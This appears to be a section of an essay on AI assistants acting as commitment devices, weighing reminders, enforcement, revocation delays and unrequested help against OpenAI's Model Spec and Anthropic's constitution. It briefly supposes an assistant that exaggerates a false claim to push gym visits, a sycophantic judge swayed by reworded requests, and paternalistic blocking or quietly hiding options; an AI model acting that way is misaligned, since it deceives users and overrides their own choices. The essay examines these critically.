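*Reminding* someone of a rule draws attention to what the present choice will mean for later ones. It works much like the suggestion in Kirby and Guastello's experiment, and so favours the rule over the impulse. A reminder of the rule's purpose need not favour the rule. "You wanted more energy for your children" would support Nina on an ordinary Tuesday, but it might also persuade the dieter to eat breakfast, whereas "You are close to your limit" could only discourage her from eating.

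*Judging exceptions* gives the assistant more power, because Ainslie's bargains depend on which excuses a person can believe. If a trusted judge confirmed that Bénabou and Tirole's runner was ill, the runner could stop without losing confidence. The judge has to be strict for this to work. Suppose the runner is ill on one day in ten and asks to be excused every day. If the judge excuses every ill day and no healthy ones, an excuse is proof of illness. If it also excuses half of the healthy days, the runner is ill on only 0.1/(0.1 + 0.45), or about 18 percent, of excused days, so an excuse is weak evidence of illness. A chatbot trained to please its users would be a poor judge, especially if they could reword the request until it agreed.

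*Enforcing* a rule can keep people from learning how strong-willed they are, as Bénabou and Tirole's model predicts, and firmer enforcement should have a larger effect. Suppose Nina thinks she is equally likely to be strong-willed or weak-willed, and that the two types would go to the gym on a difficult Tuesday with the made-up probabilities below. Bayes' rule then gives the probability she should assign to being strong-willed after a visit.

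| Arrangement | Strong-willed type goes | Weak-willed type goes | Nina's confidence that she is strong-willed after going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Modest fine for skipping | 95% | 70% | 58% |
| No way to skip | 100% | 100% | 50% |

This pattern is an inference from theory, and no experiment appears to have tested it. It also depends on what she takes as evidence. She may be proud of having set up the fine and count that as a sign of resolve. If the assistant blocks an app but lets her lift the block with a tap, leaving it in place each evening is still a free choice.

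By the same reasoning, enforcement protects Nina's confidence, which would fall from 50 to 12.5 percent if she chose freely and skipped. But it also removes her chance of gaining confidence. That may be a good trade for a recovering alcoholic, for whom one lapse could be disastrous, and a bad one for someone trying to learn that they can manage alone.

*Persuading* can change any part of the bargain, including the bargainers' aims. An assistant might give Nina better information about the benefits of exercise, which would help her judge the choice. It might also tell her that anyone who misses one week never comes back. That claim would give her a stronger reason to go today, but it is false, and if she believed it and then missed a week, she might give up. A persuader who cares only about her next visit has a motive to exaggerate like this.

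### Help requested, revoked or never requested

A request made in advance has some authority because the person has chosen the help, but that doesn't prove they understood the choice. Carrera and colleagues found that gym members accepted contracts both to exercise more and to exercise less. The request also may not serve a long-range interest, even if the dieter is calm and sincere when she asks her assistant to refuse all dessert recipes. Viganò argues that even a well-informed request should not remove options the person would need if they changed, which counts against locks that nobody can open.

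Suppose the person then tries to call off the help. If the assistant always obeys at once, it gives no more protection than a reminder. If it never obeys, the earlier self has complete control over the later one. A waiting period is a compromise based on the shape of the discount curve. The gym member with a k of 1 wants to skip only during the last three and a half hours before the workout. If cancelling took four hours, they would have to request it while they still wanted to go, so only someone whose reasons had changed would do it.

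This has two problems. A member who falls ill an hour beforehand has a good reason to cancel but has missed the deadline, so the arrangement needs exceptions, and someone has to judge them. The delay also gives no protection against a compulsion. The dieter who has asked the assistant to enforce her limit would not cancel it even four weeks ahead. If she asks at the last moment to lift it for a birthday dinner, the delay would block what may be her healthiest impulse in months. An assistant should therefore be much quicker to release people from restrictions on eating, sleep or seeing friends than from a block on gambling, because wrongly keeping those restrictions in place can do more harm.

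Help that nobody requested needs a different justification, since no self has agreed to it. Offering information is easy to defend. If someone asks for a third payday loan in a month, mentioning the total interest leaves them free to borrow, and any of their selves might be glad to know. Quietly hiding the lenders would take away that choice, even if it made them better off. A middle course is to ask whether the person wants help in future, preferably when they are not about to borrow. But repeating the offer every evening would put pressure on them to accept.

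The purpose of the help also matters when someone else has chosen it. An employer might install an assistant that discourages staff from watching videos, and call this support for their long-run selves. Some staff may be grateful, but the employer profits from their work whether or not they are. Fiduciary duties exist to control this kind of conflict of interest.

### What the developers tell their models

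OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the foundational value is faithfulness to human intent, and another is human agency, meaning people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

A passage of the Spec on immediate and longer-term wishes, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, warns against both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what someone "really" wants, which risks paternalism. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more carefully. For example, someone might regret sending an angry email, or might see on reflection that the harder choice fits their deeper commitments better.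 The model can raise such points, but must not treat its prediction of what the user would decide as a decision the user has already made.

This rule lets the present self decide after hearing from the long-run self. A tactful friend would do much the same, and the rule avoids the main fault of the trustee method, where a model's estimate of someone's interests replaced their vote. Whether it is neutral depends on when the model speaks up. A model that suggests reconsidering cake but never suggests reconsidering a skipped dinner has sided with the diet, even if it always does as the user asks. To be fair to the dieter, it would have to ask her to reconsider keeping her limit as readily as breaking it.

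Neither the angry email nor the harder choice involves a user who has asked in advance to be refused. The new Spec also covers memory, which matters because the dieter may have set her limit weeks earlier. According to Newsroom America, memories and past conversations should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. Mowshowitz adds that such context should not override the details of a request. A model that followed both instructions could remind the dieter of her limit when she asked for a dessert recipe but would then presumably give her the recipe, so she could not rely on it as a commitment device.

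OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a related reason for restraint. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale. The same worry applies to judging what is good for each user, since one company's idea of a well-run life would reach everyone who uses its models. However, the Spec describes an aim, and OpenAI says that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out.

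Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, addresses long-term interests more explicitly. Anthropic wants Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic, and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. The company also criticises technology that serves short-term impulses at the expense of long-term interests. Mowshowitz sees a wider difference between the two documents, in that OpenAI's relies on rules of action and Anthropic's on character and virtue.

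The constitution's test for reliance on Claude is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, in which case Claude can simply provide it. But if they have said they want to improve their own skills, that earlier statement can change how Claude should treat the request. The self who made the plan therefore has some influence, even when the later self only wants the answer.

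What a dieter endorses on reflection is a good test for late-night biscuits, which she regrets by morning. It is much less reliable for the limit on her eating, because she may endorse that limit every time she thinks about it, even if the diet is harming her. A model that relied on her reflective approval would help her count what she eats. To justify declining, it would need evidence of harm and would have to put her health ahead of a rule she sincerely defends.
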